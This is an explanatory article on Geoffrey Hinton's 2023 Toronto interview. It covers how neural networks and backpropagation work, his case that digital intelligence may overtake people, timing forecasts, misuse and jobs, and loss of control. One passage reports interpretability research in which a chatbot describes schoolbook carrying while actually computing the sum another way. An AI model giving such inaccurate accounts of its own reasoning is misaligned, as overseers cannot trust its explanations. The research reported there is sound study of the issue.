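# "The Godfather in Conversation": Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 University of Toronto interview on the risks of AI

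## The interview and the neural networks it explains

*The Godfather in Conversation* (2023) is a 46-minute video interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whom journalists call the godfather of AI. The University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor, published it on 22 June 2023, about seven weeks after he announced that he was leaving Google. In it he explains how neural networks work. They are programs made of many simple connected units, and their behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections. He also explains why, after fifty years of building neural networks, he now warns that people could lose control of them.

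Hinton speaks from his living room in London. The University of Toronto's page for *The Godfather in Conversation* quotes him as saying, "I'm just sounding the alarm." The university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society republished the accompanying article under the title *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*.

About twenty of the video's forty-six minutes, from 4:39 to 24:35, are a lesson on machine learning, neural nets, language and the history of the field. The longest chapter, at a little over six minutes, covers neural nets. The chapter called "Why worry?" lasts 52 seconds, though Hinton returns to the risks later, among chapters on ChatGPT, the benefits of AI, governments, large technology companies and advice to young researchers. His case that digital intelligence may overtake human intelligence depends on what a network stores and how it learns,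 so a viewer who skips the lesson has to take the rest of the argument on trust.

### Hinton's career and the departure from Google

Hinton arrived at Edinburgh as a graduate student in AI in 1972. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had been a professor of chemistry at Cambridge before taking up neural networks, but he gave up on them at about the time Hinton arrived hoping to build them. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton recalls that they argued at nearly all their meetings and sometimes shouted. He would promise to switch to the orthodox approach if he had nothing working in six months, then ask for another six months.

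Hinton then held posts at Sussex, San Diego, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon before moving to Toronto. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), he thought the work might take a century to succeed, but it took less time. Google bought his start-up for $44 million, and he worked half-time at Google from 2013 to 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and he was a joint winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

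Fortune (2023) reported in May 2023 that Hinton had resigned from Google specifically to share his concerns about unchecked AI development. Hinton's own accounts are more mixed. That same week he told EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review, that he was 75, that his memory was getting worse and that he forgot to do things when he programmed. He also said he had changed his mind about how computer models compare with the brain, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that he could now speak without any blowback on Google. A year later, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he said he would have retired at that age anyway and that speaking freely was "another reason". He told the Edinburgh interviewers that he left because he was old, and used the opportunity to give a warning.

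These accounts are broadly consistent, and none describes a resignation in protest. Sara Brown of MIT Sloan reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said he did not think Google had done anything wrong.

### Logic and learned connections

The quarrel at Edinburgh was about what intelligence consists of. Most researchers there worked on what people now call symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores facts as expressions in an unambiguous language and uses rules written by people to derive new facts from them. Given "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal", it derives "Socrates is mortal".

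A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that give the strength of each connection, rather than in rules of that kind written by people. No single weight holds a fact. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton traces his interest in this to a school friend who talked about holograms. If a hologram is cut in half, each half still shows the whole picture, only fuzzier. Memory seemed to him to work in a similar way, since people do not lose a memory each time a brain cell dies. When Thompson credited him in 2024 with the idea of modelling computers on the brain, Hinton called the story "a nice myth" and pointed out that John von Neumann and Alan Turing had both thought of it by the 1950s.

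His fellow students kept raising a mathematical objection. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published proofs about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Such a network cannot, for example, tell whether two inputs are the same. To see why for one unit, suppose it switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, where x₁ and x₂ are inputs of 0 or 1, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is a constant. To detect sameness it must switch on for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It must also stay off for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b ≤ 0 and w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no choice of weights and b meets all four conditions.

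An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can detect when both inputs are on, another can detect when both are off, and a third can switch on if either of those does. So the proofs never ruled out deeper networks, as Hinton kept saying, but nobody yet had a good way to train the units in the middle. His colleagues' doubts were reasonable, because they had programs that followed typed instructions about coloured blocks, while he had a learning method that worked for one layer.

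Symbolic AI had embarrassing failures too. At Carnegie Mellon, Hinton worked with Allen Newell, one of its founders, who was honest enough to worry about speech recognition. An elaborate rule-based system there did worse than a hidden Markov model, a fairly crude statistical model of sequences that, unlike the rule-based system, could learn from data.

### How a network could detect a bird

At EmTech, seven weeks before the video came out, Hinton explained layered networks using the example of a bird detector (transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*). An image 100 pixels wide and 100 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so it is a list of 30,000 numbers. The detector turns these into one number, the probability that the picture shows a bird.

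A unit in a neural network can detect an edge by comparing two adjacent columns of three pixels. Each pixel in the first column has a weight of +1, and each pixel in the second has a weight of −1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the weighted sum is 0 when both columns are fully bright (3 − 3) or both are completely dark. When the first column is bright and the second is dark, the sum is 3, which indicates an edge. A real network would need a great many of these units, at every position, angle and scale.

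Units in the next layer take input from the edge detectors. One responds to two edges that meet at a sharp angle, which might be a beak. Another responds to a ring of edges, which might be an eye or, as Hinton says, a knob on a fridge. In a layer further up, a unit responds when a possible beak and a possible eye are in the right position relative to each other, which is decent evidence of a bird's head. After more layers, the last unit can combine evidence of the head, the feet and the wings.

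Someone could in principle set all these weights by hand, but Hinton thinks this is more or less impossible in practice, partly because the middle layers have to be useful for detecting many things besides birds. The sequence from edge to beak to head is simplified for teaching. Hinton told Thompson that once a network has several layers, it becomes very hard to say what a unit deep inside is doing, because its effect depends on what all the other units are doing at the time.

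### One step of backpropagation

The alternative to setting weights by hand is to start with random ones and correct them. At first the detectors are useless, and a photograph of a bird might produce an output of 0.5. Hinton then asks how each weight should change to raise the output to 0.501. Backpropagation calculates this for every weight at once by working backwards from the error in the output.

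The smallest possible case has one input and one weight. Let the input x be 1 and the weight w be 0, and let the output be p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), a formula that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With w = 0 the output is 0.5. The right answer is 1, because the picture does show a bird. A common measure of the error is the log loss, −ln p, which here is 0.693. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes:

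(p − 1) × x = (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5

The minus sign means a larger weight gives a smaller loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05. The output rises to about 0.512 and the loss falls to 0.668. A second step raises the output to about 0.525. Training repeats this with many pictures, including some without birds, which push the output towards 0.

An example with one weight doesn't show why the method runs backwards, so this one adds a hidden unit between the input and the output. The input of 1 passes through a weight of 0, giving the hidden unit an activity of 0.5. That activity passes through a second weight of 1, giving an output of 0.622. The target is 1, so the output error is 0.622 − 1 = −0.378. Multiplying this error by the second weight gives −0.378 for the hidden unit, and the minus sign means the unit should have been more active. The squeezing formula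 has a slope of 0.25 at that point and the input is 1, so the rate for the first weight is −0.378 × 0.25 × 1, or about −0.094. The rate for the second weight is the output error times the hidden activity, about −0.189. After one step of size 0.1, the weights are 0.009 and 1.019, and the output is 0.625.

In a deep network, the same multiplication continues down through the layers and gives each detector a number showing whether it should have been slightly more or less active. This avoids testing each weight separately, which would mean running the network again for every one of them. Hinton put the number of connections in large language models at about a trillion. He told Thompson that backpropagation is much better than adjusting weights by hand, which he had tried in the early days on a small network, using the left mouse button to make a weight slightly smaller and the right button to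 make it slightly larger.

Hinton readily acknowledges that many groups discovered backpropagation. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues added evidence, from experiments with words, that it produces good internal representations. This means that the middle layers learn to detect useful features that nobody had specified.

### Words as lists of numbers

The only thing a symbolic program can tell from two symbols is whether they are the same or different. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. It first turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so what the network learns about cats partly carries over to dogs.

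Hinton's model from the 1980s was tiny. Its vectors had six numbers each, and its training examples were 112 short strings of symbols in which it had to predict the next symbol. About ten years later, Yoshua Bengio took basically the same network, made it much bigger, and got it to work on ordinary language. Training works as it does for the bird detector. The network gives a probability for every possible next word, and the error is larger when it gave a lower probability to the word that actually came next. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights, including the numbers in the word vectors.

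A fixed list of numbers for each word isn't enough, since many words have more than one meaning. "May" is a month and also a verb. Suppose a vector has just two numbers, for how month-like and how verb-like a word is, and "may" starts at (0.5, 0.5). In "between April and May", the vector for "April" is (1, 0), and if the network averages the two, "May" moves to (0.75, 0.25). In "she may or might not", the vector for "might" is (0, 1), so "may" moves to (0.25, 0.75).

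The network can also choose which neighbours to mix in by comparing vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. "April" and "may" score 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a word such as "between", at (0, 0), scores 0. Hinton told the Edinburgh interviewers that this comparison is a basic operation in transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, and that it makes them much more powerful. Real models use far longer vectors, learn separately what to compare and what to pass on, and repeat the process through many layers.

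In an interview recorded in January 2023, Hinton's favourite evidence for such vectors was a joke ChatGPT wrote when asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. It wrote that manufacturers endow all socks with certain inalienable rights. Hinton attributed this to vectors that place the manufacturer in the same relation to socks as God has to people. His explanation is plausible, and the joke is hard to explain as copying. But a single answer doesn't show which calculation produced it, and someone would have to look inside the network to find out.

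### Why it took until 2012

Backpropagation worked in the 1980s, but neural networks stayed on the margins for another quarter of a century. In the abstract for his talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton gives two reasons. Researchers had too few labelled examples to train millions of weights, and they found it difficult to set those weights well. Computers were another obstacle. The machine Hinton first used at Edinburgh had 64 kilobytes of memory, which about forty researchers shared.

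Critics also assumed that a network improving by small steps would get stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change makes performance worse even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. Hinton complains that they never tested whether a trained network was actually stuck, and he regards the belief as a myth that survived because it sounded obvious.

The first practical success came in speech recognition. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, got a neural network to beat the established method for the acoustic part of the task. The margin was small, but the established method had taken many years to develop. By 2012 Google had a version of the neural network running on Android phones.

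The results with images made the bigger impression. In the ImageNet challenge, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had started in 2010, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Its usual measure was the top-five error rate, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. According to Recall's *Generally AI*, a podcast summary, the best rate fell by about a tenth, from 28% to 25%, in the two years before 2012. Then two more of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now called AlexNet, which cut the rate by more than a third, to 16%.

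The learning method was old by then, but the students had a very large set of labelled photographs and much faster hardware, neither of which Hinton had in the 1980s. Hinton had realised early on that the graphics chips sold for video games suited neural networks, as he tells Tom Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning*. AlexNet is therefore good evidence that networks which had looked like a dead end were mostly held back by a lack of data and computing power. It could not show how much they would improve with more of both.

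After that, researchers switched in large numbers to neural networks, which came to be called "AI". For most of Hinton's career, "AI" had meant the symbolic approach, which he opposed. He tried to persuade people to keep saying "neural nets", but failed because politicians, funders and companies all wanted to say "AI".

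## Why Hinton expects digital systems to surpass people

For about fifty years Hinton assumed that neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like brains, but in early 2023 he stopped believing this. He gave three reasons in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), six weeks before the Toronto video came out. The first was that a Google chatbot called PaLM could explain why his jokes were funny. The second was that ChatGPT had far more general knowledge than any person, though it had only about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. The third was that identical copies of a network could share what they had learned much faster than people can by talking.

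The argument he builds on this has four premises:

1. Language models understand what they read and write.
2. Copies of a digital model can pool what they learn, and brains can't.
3. Backpropagation may be a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses.
4. Larger digital systems will therefore overtake people, probably soon.

The claim about pooling has the best support. The comparison with the brain's way of learning is the shakiest.

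### Do language models understand?

In *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton accepts that a chatbot uses statistics to predict the next word, but he thinks most people have the wrong kind of statistics in mind. He says the network extracts the meaning of a sentence and "uses the meaning of the sentence to predict the next word". He also told PBS that you need to understand what somebody is saying to do autocomplete really well.

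Hinton tested this with a puzzle, recorded in Coconote's *Exploring AI with Jeffrey Hinton*, a transcript of a 2023 episode of the television programme *60 Minutes*. The rooms in a house are blue, white or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years. What should the owner do, and why? The answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. Solving the puzzle requires comparing the one year that fading takes with the two years available, and noticing that the blue rooms won't turn white on their own.

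The Toronto interview includes a harder test, in which a programmer wrote a new programming language to see whether GPT could understand it. A model can't have memorised programs in a language that didn't exist when it was trained. How much this proves depends on how new the language was. If it was an existing language with the keywords changed, GPT could have succeeded by translating. One viewer called it maybe the most compelling story they had heard, "if true", which seems fair.

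Both tests are anecdotes, and people remember the impressive answers. The paint puzzle has only a few sensible answers (repaint the blue rooms, the yellow ones, both or neither), so a single success is weak evidence. In 2025 Hinton gave GPT-4 another riddle: if Sally has three brothers and each brother has two sisters, how many sisters does Sally have? GPT-4 answered two, but the correct answer is one, since Sally is one of the two sisters. Business Today (2025) quotes Hinton as surprised that it "still screws up on that". Users soon reported that newer OpenAI models solved the riddle, but versions of it had circulated for years as a test for chatbots, so familiarity may have helped.

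Hinton's own account of understanding allows for this sort of failure. He told PBS that large models are models of human intuition. In his example, you must choose between a world where all cats are female and all dogs male, and one where the reverse is true. Most people find the first more natural, though not for any logical reason. Hinton says this is because the pattern of brain activity for "cat" is more like the pattern for "woman" than the one for "man". A sceptic could accept all this and reply that a learned association between cats and women is what people mean by "just statistics". The example shows that people rely on such associations too, but it doesn't show that associations are enough for reasoning.

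Looking inside a model is a better way to settle that than giving it riddles. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found activity representing "Texas" on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. So it had used an intermediate step and had not simply memorised that Austin goes with Dallas.

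The same work gives reason for caution about a chatbot's answer to the "why?" in Hinton's puzzle. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A sensible explanation from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

By late 2026 the idea that these systems only recombine familiar text had become very hard to defend. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. The proof also has a version for Lean, a program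 that checks every step. It shows that networks of this general kind can do original intellectual work, which is all that Hinton's forecast requires. It is not evidence about what GPT-4 understood in 2023, and the newer systems have had much training beyond predicting the next word.

Hinton's forecast doesn't require that a model has experiences. He told PBS that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue". If a chatbot keeps telling him about Beyoncé, he may realise that it thinks he is a teenage girl, and he means "thinks" in the ordinary sense. Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI’s Emerging Power* similarly defends the claim that models grasp meaning, without taking a position on whether they feel anything.

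Hinton doesn't always separate the question of whether AI systems understand from the question of whether they are conscious. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he ended a lecture in October 2023 by suggesting that chatbots may have subjective experience. In the discussion afterwards, Shalev Lifshitz, an undergraduate, argued with him about whether they understand, and remained undecided because the answer depended on the definition. Hinton's forecast only requires defining understanding by what a system can do with unfamiliar problems. Someone who thinks real understanding requires consciousness can reject Hinton's use of the word and still have to take the forecast seriously.

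### Copies that pool what they learn

At Google, Hinton tried to save electricity by working on language models for low-power analog hardware. Digital Watch reports that this work convinced him digital computation was better. He contrasts the two in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the abstract of a talk at MIT.

A digital computer uses a lot of energy and must be made very precisely, but any suitable machine can run exactly the same weights. Hinton calls this computation immortal, because the learned knowledge survives the loss of any one machine. An analog computer could save power by exploiting the quirks of its own components, much as a brain uses its own neurons. Its weights would be no use in any other machine, so the computation is mortal and the knowledge is lost with the hardware. A new analog computer could still learn by mimicking the outputs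 of an old one, but Hinton compares this to education, which is "slow and painful".

Digital copies of a network can share what they learn more quickly than people can, by averaging the changes to their weights. Suppose the same weight is 2.0 in two copies. The copies read different texts, and backpropagation gives a change of +0.3 in one and −0.1 in the other. The average change is (0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = +0.1, so both copies set the weight to 2.1. Doing this for every weight leaves the copies identical, each having learned from both texts.

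The method works only because a given weight does the same job in both copies. The sameness detector from the Edinburgh argument shows what happens otherwise. One hidden unit, with weights (1, 1) and constant −1.5, switches on when both inputs are on. Another, with weights (−1, −1) and constant 0.5, switches on when both are off. A second network could learn the same task with the two units in the opposite order. Each network would work on its own, but averaging them unit by unit gives weights of (0, 0) and a constant of −0.5 in both places, so neither unit ever switches on and the combined network can't detect sameness. Two brains would have this problem on a much larger scale, even if someone could read out every connection.

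Hinton likes to use bits to compare how well digital systems and people share information. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits, and a full update covers all of them. In remarks collected on a web page called *Geoffrey Hinton*, he estimates that a sentence carries a few hundred bits at most and concludes that digital systems are billions of times better at sharing information. At 300 bits a sentence, one update contains as many bits as about 50 billion sentences.

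The arithmetic is correct, but it counts the bits sent between copies rather than the knowledge gained. If two copies read the same page, they send twice as many bits and learn hardly anything extra. A short sentence such as "the bridge is closed" can change a whole journey, because the listener already knows about bridges and roads. Most of an update is also redundant. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Yujun Lin and colleagues, 2018) reduced the data sent between copies by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy, though on much smaller networks than today's. Even a 600-fold cut would leave about 27 billion bits in Hinton's example, or some 90 million sentences. The advantage is therefore probably very large, but "billions of times" doesn't measure how much more knowledge the copies share.

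Averaging also dilutes what any one copy learns. Hinton told the BBC, as Fortune reported, that it was as if there were 10,000 people and whenever one of them learned something, "everybody automatically knew it". Suppose only one copy in 10,000 encounters a fact, and learning it requires a change of +0.3 in some weight. If the other copies need no change, the average change is +0.00003. Engineers can partly compensate by taking larger steps, and important facts turn up in many texts, but something that one copy learned once may still hardly register.

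A bigger difference between this picture and the chatbots people use is that a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed after release. Developers do pool weight changes across thousands of chips during training, which is how one model can absorb so much text. But after release, a copy that helps someone mend a boiler doesn't make the other copies better at mending boilers. Products that remember their users mostly save notes and feed them back in as text, and agents working in teams mostly send one another messages. Both rely on language much as people do, though they use it faster.

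Companies can collect conversations and use them to train a later version, sometimes with little delay. In 2025 the coding company Cursor described retraining its code-completion model on users' reactions to its suggestions, with each round taking about two hours. That is close to what Hinton describes, though for one narrow skill. In 2026 continuous pooling of everything that every copy experiences is still mostly hypothetical. Nothing about digital hardware rules it out, though, and that may be what matters for Hinton's longer-term argument.

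### Backpropagation and the brain

The third premise concerns how well a single learner learns without sharing. Hinton tends to conflate learning ability with sharing. He told PBS he had become convinced that the brain's learning algorithm wasn't as good, and his reason was that brains can't exchange information quickly. But 10,000 copies of a poor learner, sharing what they learn, could still beat a good learner working alone, so fast exchange isn't evidence of a better learning algorithm.

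Hinton also estimates that a large chatbot has about a trillion connections and a brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot holds thousands of times more knowledge. This suggests that it has a better way of getting information into its connections. In an 85-second chapter of the Toronto video called "Sudden realization", he recalls that his brain-like algorithms worked in small networks but that backpropagation always scaled up better. He eventually realized that this might be because backpropagation is the better algorithm, not because of a fault in his work.

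The best known of these algorithms is Forward-Forward, which he published in December 2022. Backpropagation has to store the activity of every layer and then send errors back through an exact model of the network. A brain has no obvious way to do that, and neither does an analog chip whose exact behavior nobody has measured. Forward-Forward instead gives each layer its own objective, which is to be very active for real examples and much less active for false ones, such as a picture of a 7 labelled as a 4.

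The measure of activity is "goodness", the sum of the squares of the units' outputs. If a layer of two units gives outputs of 2 and 1 for a correctly labelled picture, its goodness is 4 + 1 = 5. If it gives 1 and 1 for a mislabelled one, its goodness is 2. Training adjusts that layer's weights to raise goodness for correctly labelled pictures and lower it for mislabelled ones, and no error signal passes between layers. The layer rescales its outputs to a standard overall size before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could separate the two kinds of picture by total activity alone, without learning anything new.

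*Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports that the original Forward-Forward algorithm scored roughly 59% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. That is about 35 points below backpropagation, but most of the gap arises because the two scores come from different network designs. Hinton's own paper compared the methods on networks of the same kind and found a gap of only a few points, which made Forward-Forward look promising.

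The forward-forward algorithm has done much worse on bigger problems. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) reports that in convolutional networks, the usual type for images, its accuracy tended to fall as layers were added. The paper introduces a new variant, the first to be trained on the full ImageNet collection. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), that variant's first guess was right for 26.21% of pictures, against 76.21% for a standard network trained with backpropagation. Another improved version, in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, passed 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. As the number of categories grew, its lead over backpropagation widened on artificial tasks, but it fell further behind on real photographs. *The Price of Locality* (2026) describes the gap as persistent across variants and not yet properly explained.

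Hinton was right that his Forward-Forward algorithm works less well than backpropagation, and nearly four years of work by other people hasn't changed that. But this is only weak evidence that the brain is worse than backpropagation, since nobody knows whether the brain uses anything like Forward-Forward.

The brain, however, seems to learn far more from each sentence than digital systems do. By the age of twelve or so, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words and speaks fluently. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a hundred thousand times as much.

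The comparison with Llama 3 favors the child, who also sees, touches, and gets answers from other people, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while Llama 3 had to learn law and programming as well as conversation. Hinton's comparison of connections favors the language model. Seventy years is about 2.2 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion connections has about 45,000 for every second of its life. It has a lot of storage and little experience, whereas a language model has to fit a huge amount of text into relatively few weights. Backpropagation may be better at compressing a lot of information, and the brain better at learning from a little. Hinton's evidence fits that explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that backpropagation is better in general.

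Research on the brain hasn't settled the question either. In a 2024 paper in Nature Neuroscience, Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed that neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and that connections then change to preserve it. In simulations this learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from few examples. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* also describes a rule based on dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, that competes with backpropagation on small sets of images. Its inventors haven't reported results on full ImageNet, which is about the scale at which Forward-Forward stopped working well.

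Most of Hinton's conclusion would hold even if this premise were wrong. If the brain learns more from each example, a digital system can make up for it with more examples and more copies. The brain's advantage would still matter a good deal in fields where examples are scarce or slow to collect.

### How soon

These premises give reasons why digital systems could eventually surpass people, but they don't imply a date. Hinton bases his estimate of the timing on his impression of how fast the models are improving. According to the University of Toronto, he told CBS early in 2023 that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. By May his figures had changed, and Musto, writing for Fox News, quotes him as saying that he had long thought it was 30 to 50 years away and now thought it was "maybe only five".

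That spring, Hinton usually estimated that digital systems would surpass people in 5 to 20 years. Technology Times reports that he also wouldn't rule out a year or two, or 100 years. The Algorithmic Bridge complained at the time that readers had noticed Hinton's fear but overlooked his uncertainty. The complaint was fair, since he told PBS that predicting the future was like looking into fog, with a wall at about five years, the low end of his usual range.

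His later statements are mostly consistent with that range. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, as reported by Analytics India Magazine, he gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. In April 2025, according to PPC Land, he said 4 to 19 years and added that AI had developed faster than he expected. The original range, counted from 2023, runs from 2028 to 2043, while the newer one, counted from 2025, runs from 2029 to 2044. The forecast had therefore moved a year later despite the faster progress he described, but this shift deserves little weight because he was clearly giving round numbers.

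Hinton's forecast for mathematics is more specific. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. That now seems a long time to allow, since the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came four months later. Even several such proofs wouldn't settle the comparison, though, because mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and build theories around the answers.

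Mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof and a system can learn from a vast number of checked attempts. AI research is messier. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are half-day tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the figures don't show that an agent could run a research programme, though doubling in seven months is still very fast.

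People who follow this evidence closely draw different conclusions from it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil, debating on Patel's podcast two weeks later, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. They are forecasting slightly different things, but Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 both fall within the range Hinton gave in 2023.

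## Misuse, job loss and loss of control

Hinton thinks AI will do a great deal of good, and this is one of his main reasons for thinking that nobody will stop building it. The interview's chapter on benefits lasts about three and a half minutes, four times as long as the chapter "Why worry?". The university's summary of the interview mentions treating diseases and fighting climate change.

He was more specific in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a question-and-answer session from the week he left Google. He expected AI to get more information out of medical scans, make solar cells more efficient, predict floods and earthquakes, and take the drudgery out of nearly all written work. At EmTech he compared a doctor who had seen a thousand patients with one who had seen 100 million. The first will probably never see a disease that affects one person in 100,000, while the second will have seen about a thousand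 cases.

### The harms Hinton expects first

Hinton listed six risks at Collision, a technology conference held in Toronto the month the video came out. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* lists them as bias and discrimination, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news, "battle robots" and a threat to humanity's existence. CTV News' *Job losses and killer robots* adds surveillance that helps authoritarian states stay in power.

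Hinton worries about battle robots partly because he thinks they would make wars easier to start. Businessworld's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warns of unchecked development and potential dangers* reports his view that companies and armies would "love" wars in which the casualties were machines they could easily replace. He blames social division on the profit motive. In a June 2025 podcast interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that YouTube and Facebook show people whatever makes them indignant, because indignant people click. This problem predates chatbots and could get worse even if chatbots don't improve.

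He also told Bartlett that language models help criminals write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords, and that a small cult with a few million dollars might be able to design a set of new viruses. He has split his family's money between three Canadian banks because he is worried about cyberattacks. His claim that attacks rose about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024 is doubtful. It closely resembles a 2023 figure from the security company SlashNext, which reported a 1,265% rise in phishing emails over roughly the year after ChatGPT's release. One company's count of emails is poor evidence of how many attacks succeeded.

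Hinton doesn't dismiss misuse or job loss, but they aren't why he went public. When an audience member at EmTech asked about jobs, he replied that he was raising the alarm about AI taking control. He said that lots of other people had talked about the economic effects and that he didn't consider himself an expert on them (transcript on Coconote). He gave Bartlett a slightly different reason for focusing on takeover, saying that many people doubt it is a real risk. In IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, he calls stopping bad people from misusing AI a different and "more urgent" problem. The Toronto interview is therefore best described as a warning about loss of control from someone who expects other harms to come first.

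Some critics thought this emphasis was itself harmful. An editorial in Nature that June argued that talk of doomsday distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hinton answered at Collision that the existential risk was "not just science fiction". This doesn't really meet the objection, since talk of a real risk can still distract from other real risks. Whether it does depends on how journalists and governments respond, and Hinton offered no evidence about that.

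### Jobs

Hinton's example at EmTech was someone who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take 25 minutes and now takes five, because ChatGPT writes it and the person only checks it. If the number of letters stays the same, the health service needs only a fifth of the staff to answer them. If cheaper replies led to five times as many letters, it would need as many people as before. Economists call this response price elasticity of demand. Few people will complain more because replies come faster, so Hinton's fear of job loss is reasonable here.

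In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. In May 2023 he said he had been "off by about a factor of two", and that many systems were already better than an average radiologist. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he revised this to about a factor of three and partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism. Taken literally, these corrections move the date from 2021 to 2026 and then to 2031.

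Both corrections treat the mistake as one of timing, but it was at least as much about what radiologists do and how much work there is for them. Deena Mousa reports in *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned 48% more on average than in 2015. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, and hospitals order more scans when scans become quicker to read. Hinton has since attributed the error to the elasticity of healthcare and his incomplete understanding of the radiologist's role, according to a profile published alongside the recorded lecture *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017).

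The forecast is a good reason to doubt that a job will disappear just because AI can do the task. It is weaker evidence about office work in general, where some figures are now worrying. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reported in "1m+ missing jobs" (November 2026) that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

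The study names AI only as a possible cause. Of the 1.5 million missing jobs, 700,000 reflect an actual fall since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added if the earlier trend had continued, so that figure depends on the choice of trend line. AI also doesn't easily explain the starting date, because GPT-4 was a month old in April 2023 and few companies had reorganised around it. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates over the previous year and overhiring by many technology companies during the pandemic.

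Comparing workers inside the same companies removes some of these other explanations. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). After allowing for company-wide shocks, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. This fits the pattern of missing hires, though programming, one of the most exposed occupations, may also have been unusually sensitive to the end of low interest rates. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but nobody has yet shown that it accounts for most of the 1.5 million.

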